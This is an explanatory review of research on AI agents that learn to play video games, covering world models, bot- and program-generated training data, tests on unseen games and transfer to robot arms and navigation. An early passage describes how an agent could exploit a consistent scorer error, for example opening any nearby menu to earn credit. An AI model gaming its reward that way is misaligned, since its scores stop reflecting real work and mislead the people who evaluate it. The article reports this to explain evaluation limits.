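Suppose the scorer passes 90 percent of real successes and 5 percent of failures. If the agent puts out the campfire in 5 of 100 attempts, slightly more than half of the attempts that pass are failures. Once the agent succeeds half the time, about one in 20 passing attempts is a failure.

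Random errors of this kind partly cancel out, but an agent can learn to exploit a consistent one. If the scorer passed any attempt that ended with a menu on the screen, an agent asked to open the workshop menu could learn to open whichever menu was closest. Pantograph's agent Pan could learn a similar shortcut when its goal is a picture.

The comparison with people depends on this scorer too. The agent had trained for several rounds to raise its score, while the people had simply played. The rubric also takes off points for unnecessary actions, so someone who looks around before putting out the fire may score lower than an agent that walks straight to it. The shelter is better evidence that the agent improved, because the game determines whether one was built.

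### Practice inside a world model

The SIMA Team also ran its loop in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates a scene and redraws it as the user moves. The agent practised finding things in generated city scenes, and its scores rose on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most tasks in generated natural scenes, where it had not practised.

Genie 3 is a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation from what came before and what the player did:

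$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\; a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

An agent can practise inside such a model without a copy of the game running. This would matter most for robots, which can break things while they learn. Minecraft agents had already learned this way without human examples. The agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to collect diamonds from scratch in 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. However, it used modified controls with shortcuts for crafting, and it received a list of what it was carrying.

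#### Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues set themselves a harder problem with the agent's successor, Dreamer 4. It had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard and learn only from the 2,541 hours of contractor recordings that OpenAI had released, without playing the real game until its final test. They trained it in three stages:

1. **Learning to predict.** A network learned to generate the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's inputs.
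2. **Learning to copy.** The team added outputs to the network that predict the player's next actions and the reward for a given task. There were 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. OpenAI's recordings include a list of game events, which shows when a player completed each one.
3. **Practising.** Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy chose an action, the world model generated the result, and the reward output judged it. This repeated, with each generated frame serving as input for the next.

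The second stage could have biased the world model toward predicting success. To teach the policy useful skills, the team trained it on clips in which players completed a task. A frame predictor trained only on those clips would have learned that attempts usually succeed, so the team trained it on an unselected sample instead. They also withheld the current task from the frame predictor, because the task "mine a diamond" would have been evidence that a diamond was about to appear, wherever the agent dug.

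In the third stage, the agent estimated how much reward to expect from each situation and compared this with how the imagined attempt turned out. The team put the situations that turned out at least as well as expected in a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ and the rest in $\mathcal{D}^-$. Training minimised

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-}\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

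Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action taken in it, and $N$ the number of situations. The first term makes actions in disappointing situations less likely, and the second makes actions in the others more likely. With $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the two sets of situations count equally. The last term, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.3, penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy learned from the players.

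OpenAI's agent had a similar penalty, which grew large when the agent stopped doing something that people do. Dreamer 4 swaps the two policies in the formula, so its penalty grows large when the agent starts doing something that people hardly ever do. If practice raises the probability of a rare action from 0.001 to 0.1, Dreamer 4's penalty is 0.37, while OpenAI's would be 0.10. Dreamer 4's version suits practice in a world model, because the model has had little chance to learn what rare actions lead to.

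When a person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall and riding a boat, 14 worked. Only five worked in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill in large structures the player had never built after the player placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else.

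#### How far Dreamer 4 got

The team tested each agent in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds, for an hour in each. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent got each item. "Cloning only" is a policy trained from scratch on the contractors' task clips. "Before practice" is Dreamer 4 after the second stage.

| Item | OpenAI's policy, early-game version | Cloning only | Dreamer 4, before practice | Dreamer 4 |
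|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Practice made almost no difference to the agent's success rate for items up to the stone pickaxe, but raised it from 17 to 29 percent for the iron pickaxe. The agent also got diamonds for the first time, in seven of 1,000 runs. When it made an iron pickaxe, it took 13 minutes on average, down from 17.

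Dreamer 4 had most of its lead over OpenAI's policy before any practice. One reason is that it worked through a fixed list of tasks (10 logs, 20 planks, a crafting table and so on), while OpenAI's policy could not be given a goal. Agents trained by cloning made a stone pickaxe in 9 percent of runs without tasks and 54 percent with them. Learning to predict video raised the figure further, to 89 percent.

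Hafner and colleagues report using a hundred times less data than OpenAI, but that figure counts all the video OpenAI found. They used about 28 times less than the amount OpenAI's policy was trained on.

Dreamer 4 did not become better than the people it copied. Given an hour, it made iron pickaxes and found diamonds less often than OpenAI's contractors apparently did in ten minutes. OpenAI's agent beat the contractors at both after practising in the real game. Practising in an imagined game, as Dreamer 4 did, is safer but has so far produced less capable agents.

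World models could also use video that has no recorded inputs. When the team gave its model the players' inputs for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's predictions responded to actions almost as accurately as when it had all the inputs. On two measures of image similarity, it achieved 85 and 100 percent of the improvement it gained with all of them.

### A world model trained on bots

Building a world model may not require human players. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained one on Rocket League, a football game played with cars, without using any human play. General Intuition and the research lab Kyutai collaborated on the work with Epic Games, which owns Rocket League.

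A bot called Nexto drove all four cars in 82,983 two-against-two matches. Nexto learned by playing against copies of itself, and it reads the positions and speeds of the cars and ball directly from the game. The matches lasted about 10,000 hours in total, so one recording per player makes about 40,000 hours of video, as much as NitroGen's whole dataset.

Using bots gave the team the exact inputs of all four players for each frame. Most world models treat all but one player as part of the environment. MIRA takes all four players' inputs and generates all four views at 20 frames a second on one graphics processor. Its video quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period the team measured.

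During MIRA's training, the team sometimes hid a player's inputs, so the model had to predict what that car would do. It can therefore drive any car the user doesn't control, although it is not a separately trained player. Hu and colleagues also suggest that agents could learn inside such a model by playing against themselves. That could take them past human players, since they would not be trained to match human play.

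The drawback is that the recordings show only one bot's style on three maps, which the team acknowledges as a limitation. An inexperienced agent practising inside MIRA would soon drive in ways that Nexto never does, and the model's predictions are probably least reliable in those situations. People can drive the cars in the team's live demo, however, so the model can handle at least some play unlike Nexto's.

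### Programs and AI models as teachers

Two papers from November 2026 replace recordings of human players with play by software, and use the game's internal state to judge how well the software played.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, had a coding agent adapt 568 web games and write tasks for them, with a measure of progress and a test for success. Two kinds of AI player then recorded 307 hours of play:

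- **A program written for each game.** A coding agent writes it, and the program then plays at full speed. It receives only information that a person could get from the screen, such as the positions of visible objects.
- **A vision-language model.** It plays from screenshots, with the game paused while it chooses, and writes a short note explaining each action.

Writing a program cost about $11 a game, and running it cost 13 cents an hour, compared with $55 an hour for the vision-language model. The saving over human players was small. The team recorded about 40 minutes of program play per game, and hiring a person at $20 an hour to play for that long would have cost about $13. Programs become much cheaper than people only when researchers want many hours of the same game.

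Training gave more weight to the last few actions before progress went up, and less to repeated actions that achieved nothing and to the final moments of failed attempts. This is one way a model can become better than the average player it imitates, because it copies the useful parts of an attempt more than the rest. On games the model had not trained on, its average progress was 28.6 percent with this weighting and 23.9 percent without it.

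When the model was also allowed to reason before each move, training raised its progress on these 50 games from 14.3 to 31.2 percent. People playing the games for the first time reached 69.4 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 62.7 percent. The game was paused while the trained model chose each action, whereas the people played in real time.

Checks based on a game's internal state can also be wrong. The team compared automatically built tasks for 20 games with the original games, and 72 percent were correct when a cheaper model built them, compared with 94 percent when a stronger one did. In one game, the progress measure stopped at 0.9 because it missed later events in the story. One of the AI players reported this, and the coding agent fixed it. An agent trained on the faulty version would have received no credit for finishing the game.

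*APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used expert programs both to demonstrate play and to correct it. The team wrote one for each of nine browser games, including Pac-Man and Chrome's dinosaur game. The programs read the game's internal state and succeeded in 93 percent of attempts. A large vision-language model playing the same tasks from screenshots succeeded in 16 percent.

A small vision-language model then learned from 1,125 successful recordings, about eight hours of play. Its success rate rose from 4.7 to 43.3 percent, still less than half its teachers' rate. Because the recordings showed only successful play, they contained few examples of recovering from trouble. In one game, the trained model slid off a conveyor belt and did nothing while it fell onto spikes.

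In the next stage, the model played while the expert program chose the action it would have taken at each step. Training pushed the model towards the expert's action. The model also sampled several actions and received a reward for each one that had the same effect as the expert's. The team gave more weight to moments when a mistake would be fatal, which it found by simulating several wrong actions in a row and checking whether the expert could still recover. After this training, the model steered in mid-air to avoid the spikes, and its overall success rate rose to 57.8 percent.

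That gain depended on combining the parts. When the team used only the push towards the expert's action, success fell to 28.1 percent, below where this stage had started, and it was 39.4 percent with only the rewards. The team did not test the model on other games.

Practice that rewards the model only for matching the expert's moves can fix its mistakes, but it is a poor way to surpass the expert, because a better move earns a reward of zero, the same as a fatal mistake.

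## How well do they play games they have never seen?

A test can be new to an agent in four ways, and each one leaves the agent less of its training to rely on.

| What is new | Example | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A Minecraft world it has not visited | The game's rules, menus, look and controls |
| The task | An instruction that did not appear in training | The same, but in a new combination |
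| The game, of a familiar type | A second Viking survival game | Habits such as chopping, fighting and opening menus |
| The game, of an unfamiliar type | A story game about sucking up slime, after training on survival games | Moving, aiming and reading the screen |

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for all four, so readers have to check which one a claim is about.

### New places and new tasks in a familiar game

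Most tests use at least a new starting state. For example, SIMA 2 earned its near-human scores in its training games when starting from saved positions that were not in its training data.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lumine*, tested a much bigger change of setting. Their agent plays Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy game, and writes its mouse movements and key presses as text. After training in the region of Mondstadt, it finished the first act of the story, about an hour of play, as efficiently as an expert. The team then tried it in Liyue, a region missing from its training. It found its way there and completed the opening mission, which also takes about an hour. The landscape and characters were new, but the controls, menus and the on-screen markers that lead players to their next objective were the same.

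*Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built at ByteDance on more than 800 new Minecraft tasks, in worlds it had not trained in. The agent completed 72 percent of the tasks that involve exploring and handling objects, 55 percent of the crafting tasks and 66 percent of the fights. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games (tokens are the small units into which a model divides text and images) raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42 to 65 percent. This also made the dataset much larger, so the gain may have come from the variety of games, the amount of data, or both.

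Human play may not be the best preparation for new tasks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, trained two copies of a small vision-language model on about 8.7 hours of Minecraft each, one on recordings of human players and the other on recordings of programs that read the game's internal state but played through the keyboard and mouse. On 136 tasks that neither copy had trained on, the one trained on the programs' play led by 10 to 18 percentage points throughout training. A third copy, trained on 40 hours of human play, also did worse overall than the copy trained on the programs' play, though it did better in crafting menus. The programs do not wander or pause, so nearly every step in their recordings serves the instruction.

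### NitroGen: sixteen actions from one frame

NVIDIA's NitroGen trained on videos of more than 1,000 games, with the players' inputs read from controllers shown on screen, so it should be well prepared for a new game. It takes a single frame, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. Each action specifies which of 16 buttons are pressed and gives the positions of the two joysticks as four numbers. Magne and colleagues found that adding earlier frames did not help, and that producing 16 actions together made the agent's behaviour more consistent than producing one at a time.

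The network generates these actions by *flow matching*, a method that some image generators also use. In training, the program takes a player's real sequence of 16 actions, $a$, and an equally long list of random numbers, $\epsilon$. It mixes them in a proportion $u$ between 0 and 1, and the network $v_\theta$ learns from the mixture and the frame $o$:

$$x_u = (1-u)\,\epsilon + u\,a, \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v_\theta(x_u, o, u) - (a-\epsilon)\bigr\rVert^2$$

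The target $a-\epsilon$ is the direction from the random numbers to the player's actions. During play, NitroGen starts from fresh random numbers and takes 16 small steps, each in the direction the network predicts, to produce a sequence of actions.

Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike network, trained with a squared error, aimed for the middle when players went either left or right. NitroGen is also trained with a squared error, but it avoids this by starting from a random number and adjusting it in steps to produce an action. Suppose half the players at a fork push the stick fully left (−1) and half fully right (+1). If the starting number is slightly above zero, the steps move it to +1, and if it is slightly below, to −1, so NitroGen goes each way about half the time, as the players do.

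Without further training, NitroGen completed many of 30 tasks, such as fighting a boss or reaching a given place, in ten commercial games. The team did not exclude these games from the training data, so the tasks mostly tested how the model handled new starting states. Some of the games have the same levels in every playthrough, which the model may have seen in training, while others generate new levels each time. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two kinds of game, but with 15 attempts per game, they could easily have missed a modest one.

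#### The held-out games

To test NitroGen on an unseen game, the team pretrained the model on all the other games in the data, then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from the missing game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from random weights on the same play, with the same computing budget. They ran this test with a 3D action role-playing game and with a roguelike seen from above at an angle, whose levels change on each attempt.

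| Held-out game | Tasks | Relative gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | All, average over several amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | All, average over several amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Combat, with 30 hours of data | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Navigation, with 30 hours of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Tasks specific to the game, with 30 hours of data | 5% |

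These gains are relative, so if the network trained from scratch won 20 fights out of 100, a gain of 52 percent would mean winning about 30. The pattern is consistent with pretraining teaching skills that many games share. Combat and navigation are similar across hundreds of games, and action role-playing games make up over a third of NitroGen's data. A mechanic unique to one game has to be learned from that game.

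A game is no longer unseen once a model has been fine-tuned on 30 hours of it. Other teams have since tried NitroGen on standard tests without any fine-tuning, and it did very badly. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave it 300 Minecraft tasks with eight attempts at each, and it completed none of them. In Liu and colleagues' test on five 3D games, its average score was 0.064, where 1 is perfect. These tests put NitroGen at a disadvantage because they give the goal in words, which it cannot read. But it scored only 0.014 in Monster Shoot, a game whose goal should be fairly easy to guess.

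### SIMA 2 and the first-time players

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in ASKA before it had any training or practice in the game. The type of game was familiar, though, because SIMA 2 had trained on Valheim, another Viking survival game. The team also tested it on 50 Minecraft tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each in 15 different worlds.

The first SIMA could do only the simplest things in ASKA, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In MineDojo it managed two of the 50 kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26, including mining coal and fighting zombies. When asked to find a campfire in ASKA, SIMA 2 looked around, noticed one in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found it. It also found the right buttons in unfamiliar menus by reading their labels.

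The figure of 26 out of 50 is generous if one success in 15 worlds is enough to count. Ouyang and colleagues tested their agent, Player-1, on a larger set of MineDojo tasks. Its smaller version completed 70 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but succeeded in only 38 percent of all attempts.

Minecraft was also not entirely new to SIMA 2. The agent had never trained on playing it, but its Gemini model had learned from the web, which has a lot of text and images about the game. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see whether this knowledge would help. ASKA, which came out only in June 2024, is a better test of how the agent plays an unfamiliar game.

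#### A comparison with people

*SIMA 2* compares its agent with people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. Given written instructions on the controls, these players succeeded at about 32 percent of 25 ASKA tasks and 19 percent of 16 MineDojo tasks. The paper concludes that the agent's first attempts are approaching those of a person new to the game.

The team warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people and the agent failed for different reasons. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places, so a longer time limit would probably help people more.

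Another problem is that the team counted only each person's first attempts, because players learned a game's controls and layout within two or three tasks. This keeps the comparison fair to the agent but leaves out people's main advantage in a new game, which is how quickly they learn it. SIMA 2's weights do not change while it plays, and it needed several rounds of training to improve in ASKA.

#### A game unlike the others

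*The Gunk* is a story game in which the player clears slime from a planet with a handheld suction tool. SIMA 2's training games had nothing like its dark look, plot or main tool. With a person telling it what to do at each stage, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, climbing ledges, jumping gaps and clearing two areas of slime. When the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, it inferred that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

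This is the most impressive thing SIMA 2 did in an unfamiliar game, and an agent without a language model could hardly have done it. But it is a single demonstration, and a person did the planning. The team also had SIMA 2 walk to landmarks in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3. The scenes looked unfamiliar, but walking to a named object is what SIMA 2 had practised most.

### Preparing an agent for unknown controls

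A new game may use a different key for jumping, or turn the view twice as far for the same mouse movement. An agent that has only memorised the controls of its training games will press the wrong key or turn too far, even if it has chosen the right action. Wang and colleagues trained Game-TARS specifically to handle such differences.

Game-TARS is a vision-language-action model trained on over 20,000 hours of play in more than 500 games, along with ordinary images, text and recordings of computer work. Some players spoke their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute while playing, and a program turned the speech into written reasoning. The recorded inputs lagged behind the video, as they do in NitroGen's labels, so the team tracked the mouse cursor in each frame, compared its path with the recorded movements, and shifted the inputs to match.

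Three further steps help with unknown controls:

1. **Swapping keys.** In some recordings, the team replaced one key with another, such as W with X, and stated in the prompt that X means "move forward". The model then had to read the prompt to know which key to press.
2. **Showing examples.** The prompt could include short clips of a key being pressed and its effect. Sometimes the team hid the written description, so the clips were the only guide.
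3. **Rescaling the mouse.** The team multiplied all mouse movements in a stretch of play by a random factor. The model had to infer the factor from how far the view had turned after earlier movements, which is why each training sequence ran to at least 80 frames.

The third step deals with differences in mouse sensitivity, which can spoil a policy trained on several players. NitroGen receives one frame and no record of its past actions, so it cannot measure the sensitivity during play.

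Wang and colleagues then tried Game-TARS in four 3D browser games it had not seen. It did about as well as people new to them, and better in a jumping game and a flying game. But the attempts were very short. Two of the games ended after 20 seconds, and in the racing game only the time to the first checkpoint counted. The team also took the best of five attempts and paused the games while the model computed. The result is evidence of quick control in a new game, but not of the ability to finish one.

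Game-TARS earned an average reward of 14.5 on four maps of ViZDoom, a research version of Doom, without having trained on the game. Three general-purpose models earned less, with GPT-5 at 11.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 9.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet at 7.7.

Without any fine-tuning, Lumine completed a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours. These are the longest stretches of play in unseen games by any agent discussed here. But Wuthering Waves is an open-world fantasy game that closely resembles Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same studio as Genshin and has similar menus, dialogue and objective markers. Its turn-based fights are different, but they also give the agent time to choose its actions. Lumine's success is strong evidence that skills carry over between closely related games.

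### Which skills carry over

To test models on games they had never seen, Liu and colleagues had a coding agent write 41 small games on the platform Roblox, along with a program to play each one. Some pairs of tasks shared a scene but had different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so a model could not succeed at both by ignoring the instruction.

They then trained copies of one model on different groups of these games and tested them on three unseen games built with different software, Unreal Engine 5. Monster Shoot requires aiming, Obstacle Run requires running and jumping, and Last Stand requires dodging. Each score is the average of ten attempts.

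| Training games | Monster Shoot | Obstacle Run | Last Stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Running and jumping | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| None (random actions) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The models' skills carried over easily to a game that looked different and ran on different software. But a model that had never practised aiming got nothing in Monster Shoot, even if it could dodge well. Practice at running and jumping made the models worse at Last Stand, because they kept moving forward and fell.

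The team chose its mixture of training games partly by surveying the tasks in public benchmarks, so the final agent had already been trained in the skills that the unseen games required. A different model that the team trained only on Minecraft scored an average of 0.028 over five Unreal games, about the same as random actions. Lumine also learned from a single game but succeeded in others, which suggests that how closely the training games resemble the new ones matters more than how many there are.

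Practice in one set of games can also improve play in another. Ouyang and colleagues first trained Player-1 on 16 hours of human play from 172 games, then trained it by reinforcement learning in 16 small games they had written, which cover aiming, combat, driving, navigation and one crafting menu. The smaller version's success rate on 300 MineDojo tasks rose from 10.5 to 38.3 percent. None of the reinforcement learning took place in Minecraft, though the human recordings included some Minecraft play. Nearly all the gain came in combat, where success rose from 12.5 to 52.3 percent. Success at gathering resources, which the 16 games barely cover, rose only from 6.6 to 10.4 percent.

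Practicing in a wider variety of games also helped. On a smaller set of Minecraft tasks, practice in two games raised success from 18 to 39 percent, while the same amount of practice spread over all 16 games raised it to 52 percent.

### Is gameplay training still needed?

In 2025, Gemini models without gameplay training failed more than nine in ten of the SIMA Team's tasks. Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose models from late 2026 on a different set of tasks, in Minecraft with written instructions, and those models did better.

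| Model | Gameplay it trained on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | No special training | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No special training | 74.3% |
| Agent of Liu and colleagues | 150 hours, played by programs | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No special training | 68.9% |
| Game-TARS | About 22,000 hours, mostly played by people | 64.5% |
| OpenAI's 2022 policy | About 70,000 hours of Minecraft | 3.5% |

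OpenAI's policy was bound to score low because it takes no instructions, so the other rows are more informative. Two general-purpose models beat every agent trained specifically to play, and a third came within a point of the best of those agents. "No special training" means only that Liu and colleagues used the general-purpose models without further training. The models' makers may well have included some gameplay in the original training data.

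These models probably know Minecraft best, so unseen games are a better test. Jiang and colleagues found the same ranking on 50 held-out web games, where GPT-6.1 Sol came within seven points of people new to the games. Claude Opus 5.5 made 58.9 percent progress, and the smaller Player-1 made 19.0 percent.

#### When training on games makes a model worse

*Scaling in Games*, an October 2026 paper by Kuan Zhang, Yukun Chen and colleagues, tried to extend the training approach behind language models to games. The team further pretrained existing vision-language models on up to 1,600 hours of human play from 80 games. Several other teams have tested the resulting models, called GameScaling, and the results depend heavily on the game.

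In the five unseen Unreal games, the GameScaling model with 9 billion weights scored 0.361, more than five times NitroGen's score. A general model from the Qwen family with 397 billion weights scored 0.106. On Jiang and colleagues' web games, however, GameScaling made 9.6 percent progress, while Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of the same size with no gameplay training, made 14.3 percent. On GameWorld, another set of browser games, GameScaling made 23.6 percent and Qwen3.5-9B made 30.0 percent.

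The likely reason is that GameScaling lost much of its ability to reason. Ouyang and colleagues found that it scored 17 to 19 percent on tests of mathematics, science and logic, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 63 percent. Many web games are puzzles or have unfamiliar rules, and quick reactions help little until the player understands the game.

This loss is avoidable, since Player-1 stayed within a point of its original score on the same tests. Gameplay training can still improve a small model a great deal. Training on play by software raised the progress of Jiang and colleagues' 9-billion-weight agent on GameWorld from 30.0 to 53.1 percent, ahead of the general-purpose model Claude Haiku 5.5 at 47.0 percent.

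#### Games that do not wait

Liu and colleagues' agent also beat general-purpose models in the five unseen Unreal games, averaging 0.640 against 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.463 for GPT-5.5. Its advantage was largest in shooting and in a game about following cues, but GPT-5.5 was clearly better in Scene Escape, scoring 0.72 against the agent's 0.42. These general-purpose models date from earlier in 2026, and the comparison leaves out the ones that did best in Minecraft.

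The Unreal games, like Jiang and colleagues' web games, paused while a model chose its next action. GPT-6.1 Sol played the web games at 354 steps an hour, or about one every ten seconds, and an enemy in a shooter can act in much less time. Liu and colleagues' agent has a short delay because it has only 4 billion weights, plans its inputs a fifth of a second at a time, and does not write out any reasoning.

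More reasoning can also make an agent play worse. When Game-TARS reasoned before every action, its score in the number puzzle 2048 rose from 445 to 986, but its reward in Doom fell from 13.2 to 7.2. Sometimes it wrongly concluded that it had reached a goal and stopped. When it reasoned only at difficult moments, it got 924 in 2048 and 11.5 in Doom.

One of the original reasons for training on gameplay was that no other method could make a model play from the screen at all. General-purpose models can now do this, so the remaining reasons are speed and cost. These reasons are strongest in fast 3D games, where a large model that thinks for ten seconds is too slow to win.

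## Does what they learn help outside games, in robots and on computers?

Most teams that train agents on gameplay hope to use them outside games. How much of what an agent learns carries over depends on what the new task has in common with a game.

To go through a gate, a player turns until the gap in the fence is in the middle of the screen, walks forward, and corrects course when the gap drifts to one side. A four-legged robot with a front camera can do the same if its built-in software already turns commands such as "forward" and "left" into leg movements. The robot could reuse a game-trained agent's visual features for picking out a gap, its way of choosing each movement from the current picture, and some of its steering skill.

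Picking up a cup with a robot arm has much less in common with doing it in a game. In a game, the player looks at the cup and presses E, and the cup appears in the inventory. A robot arm has to set six or seven joints many times a second and grip the cup firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Neither the screen nor the keyboard log records force, so a robot can't learn from gameplay how hard to squeeze. Gameplay also contains no information about the joints of any particular robot.

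Some robot makers think force matters more than anything a camera can capture. The newsletter *Long live World Action Models* describes RLDX-1, a model from the Korean start-up RLWRLD that uses force readings from the robot's joints as well as camera images. On a humanoid robot, it succeeded about 90 percent of the time at tasks where comparable models stayed below 30 percent. RLDX-1 also trained on extra data made by a video generator, so force readings may not explain the whole gap.

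An agent trained on gameplay needs some robot data before it can control a robot. To test whether the gameplay helps, researchers can compare a model trained on gameplay and then robot data with the same model trained on robot data alone.

### Robot arms

Choi and colleagues made that comparison on several robot tasks. They started from InternVL3-1B, the same small vision-language model that they had turned into a labeller for gameplay video. They prepared it in three ways:

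1. **No gameplay.** The model went straight to robot training.
2. **Recorded play.** It first learned to predict players' inputs from 259 hours of recordings, going through them three times.
3. **Recorded and pseudo-labelled play.** It first went once through 1,055 hours of YouTube video, with inputs guessed by the labeller, and then three times through the 259 hours.

Key presses mean nothing to a robot arm, so the team replaced the part of the network that produced them. The new part predicts the arm's next eight movements at once. Its inputs are a picture from a fixed camera, another from a camera on the arm's wrist, the current position of the arm, and an instruction in words. Fine-tuning on robot demonstrations then minimised the gap between the predicted movements $\hat a$ and the demonstrated ones $a$:

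$$\min_\theta \sum_t \sum_{k=0}^{7} \bigl\lVert \hat a_{t+k} - a_{t+k} \bigr\rVert_1$$

What can carry over from the games is everything below the new output, meaning the weights that interpret pictures and relate them to action.

The main test was LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks each. The team trained a separate policy for each suite and ran each policy 500 times. The table gives success rates in percent.

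| Suite | What changes between tasks | No gameplay | Recorded play | Recorded and pseudo-labelled play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the objects are | 94.4 | 95.8 | 89.6 |
| Object | Which objects there are | 97.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Goal | What to do with them | 93.6 | 98.6 | 93.8 |
| Long | All of these, in longer tasks | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Average | | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |

Training on recorded play raised the average score by almost 12 points, bringing it close to the 97.1 scored by the best model in the team's comparison, which has seven times as many weights. But more than four-fifths of the gain came from the Long suite, where the model trained without gameplay did unusually badly.

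The short training schedule may explain part of that. To save time, the team fine-tuned for a tenth of the steps in the recipe they were following. For about the first 1,000 steps, the model without gameplay hardly improved, while the one with gameplay improved from the start. This is good evidence that gameplay pretraining lets a model learn a robot task faster, but we don't know whether the model with gameplay would still be ahead after the full schedule. The larger model that scored 97.1 reached 94.5 on the Long suite with no gameplay, although it had pretrained on robot data.

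Each LIBERO figure also comes from one training run. With 500 attempts per suite, chance differences between attempts have little effect on the result, but a second run with a different random seed could score several points higher or lower.

#### Smaller gains on two other tests

On Meta-World, another simulated benchmark for robot arms, the team reports an average success rate of 19.9 percent for the model trained without gameplay and 25.0 percent for the one trained with recorded play, which they call a relative gain of about 25 percent. That average weights four difficulty levels equally, although the benchmark has 28 easy tasks and only five very hard ones. Across all attempts, the model without gameplay succeeded 176 times in 500 and the one with recorded play 185 times. The second model did better at the harder tasks and slightly worse at the easy ones.

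The only physical test used an SO101, a cheap desktop robot arm that had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. The team recorded 208 demonstrations for training and ran each policy 30 times. The policy trained without gameplay succeeded in 70 percent of its attempts, and the two trained with gameplay each succeeded in 80 percent.

The two policies succeeded 21 and 24 times. If both had a true success rate of 75 percent, their totals would still differ by three or more about 45 percent of the time, so the result is almost as consistent with no benefit from pretraining as with a real one. It does show that a policy pretrained on shooters and farming games can learn a physical task, which could not be assumed.

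### When guessed labels help

The navigation results were the opposite. CANVAS tests a robot in simulated places, including a gallery, an office, an orchard and a street. The human guidance the robot gets, such as a rough sketch of a route, is sometimes precise and sometimes misleading.

| Pretraining | Success on CANVAS | Successes in 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No gameplay | 75.3% | 113 |
| Recorded play | 75.3% | 113 |
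| Recorded and pseudo-labelled play | 83.3% | 125 |

Recorded play had helped the arm a lot, but here it did not change the total number of successes. Adding the pseudo-labelled video brought 12 more successes, and the whole gain came from runs with misleading guidance. In those runs, successes out of 15 rose from 8 to 13 in the orchard, from 8 to 11 on the pavement beside a street, and from 5 to 8 in the gallery.

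Choi and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each task requires. Handling objects requires exact movements, so accurate labels from real players matter more than the amount of data. Finding a way through an orchard requires higher-level planning, so a policy benefits from a larger and more varied set of gameplay, even if some labels are wrong.

The kinds of error the labeller makes support this. If it marks a forward key press a twentieth of a second late as the player heads for a door, an agent trained on the recording still learns that people walk towards doors. But if it makes a mouse movement a third too large, even in the right direction, the agent learns the wrong relation between how far away a target looks and how far to move. A gripper needs the right relation to close on a mug.

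There are reasons to doubt this account, though. If it were right, the extra video should have helped on the Long suite, which depends more than the others on doing things in a sensible order, but success there fell from 93.6 to 87.2 percent. Meta-World and the real arm also test handling, but the pseudo-labelled video did almost no harm there (180 successes in 500 with it and 185 without, and 24 in 30 either way). The damage appears only on LIBERO, in single training runs. The benefit on CANVAS could also be chance, since two equally good policies would differ by 12 or more successes in 150 about one time in ten.

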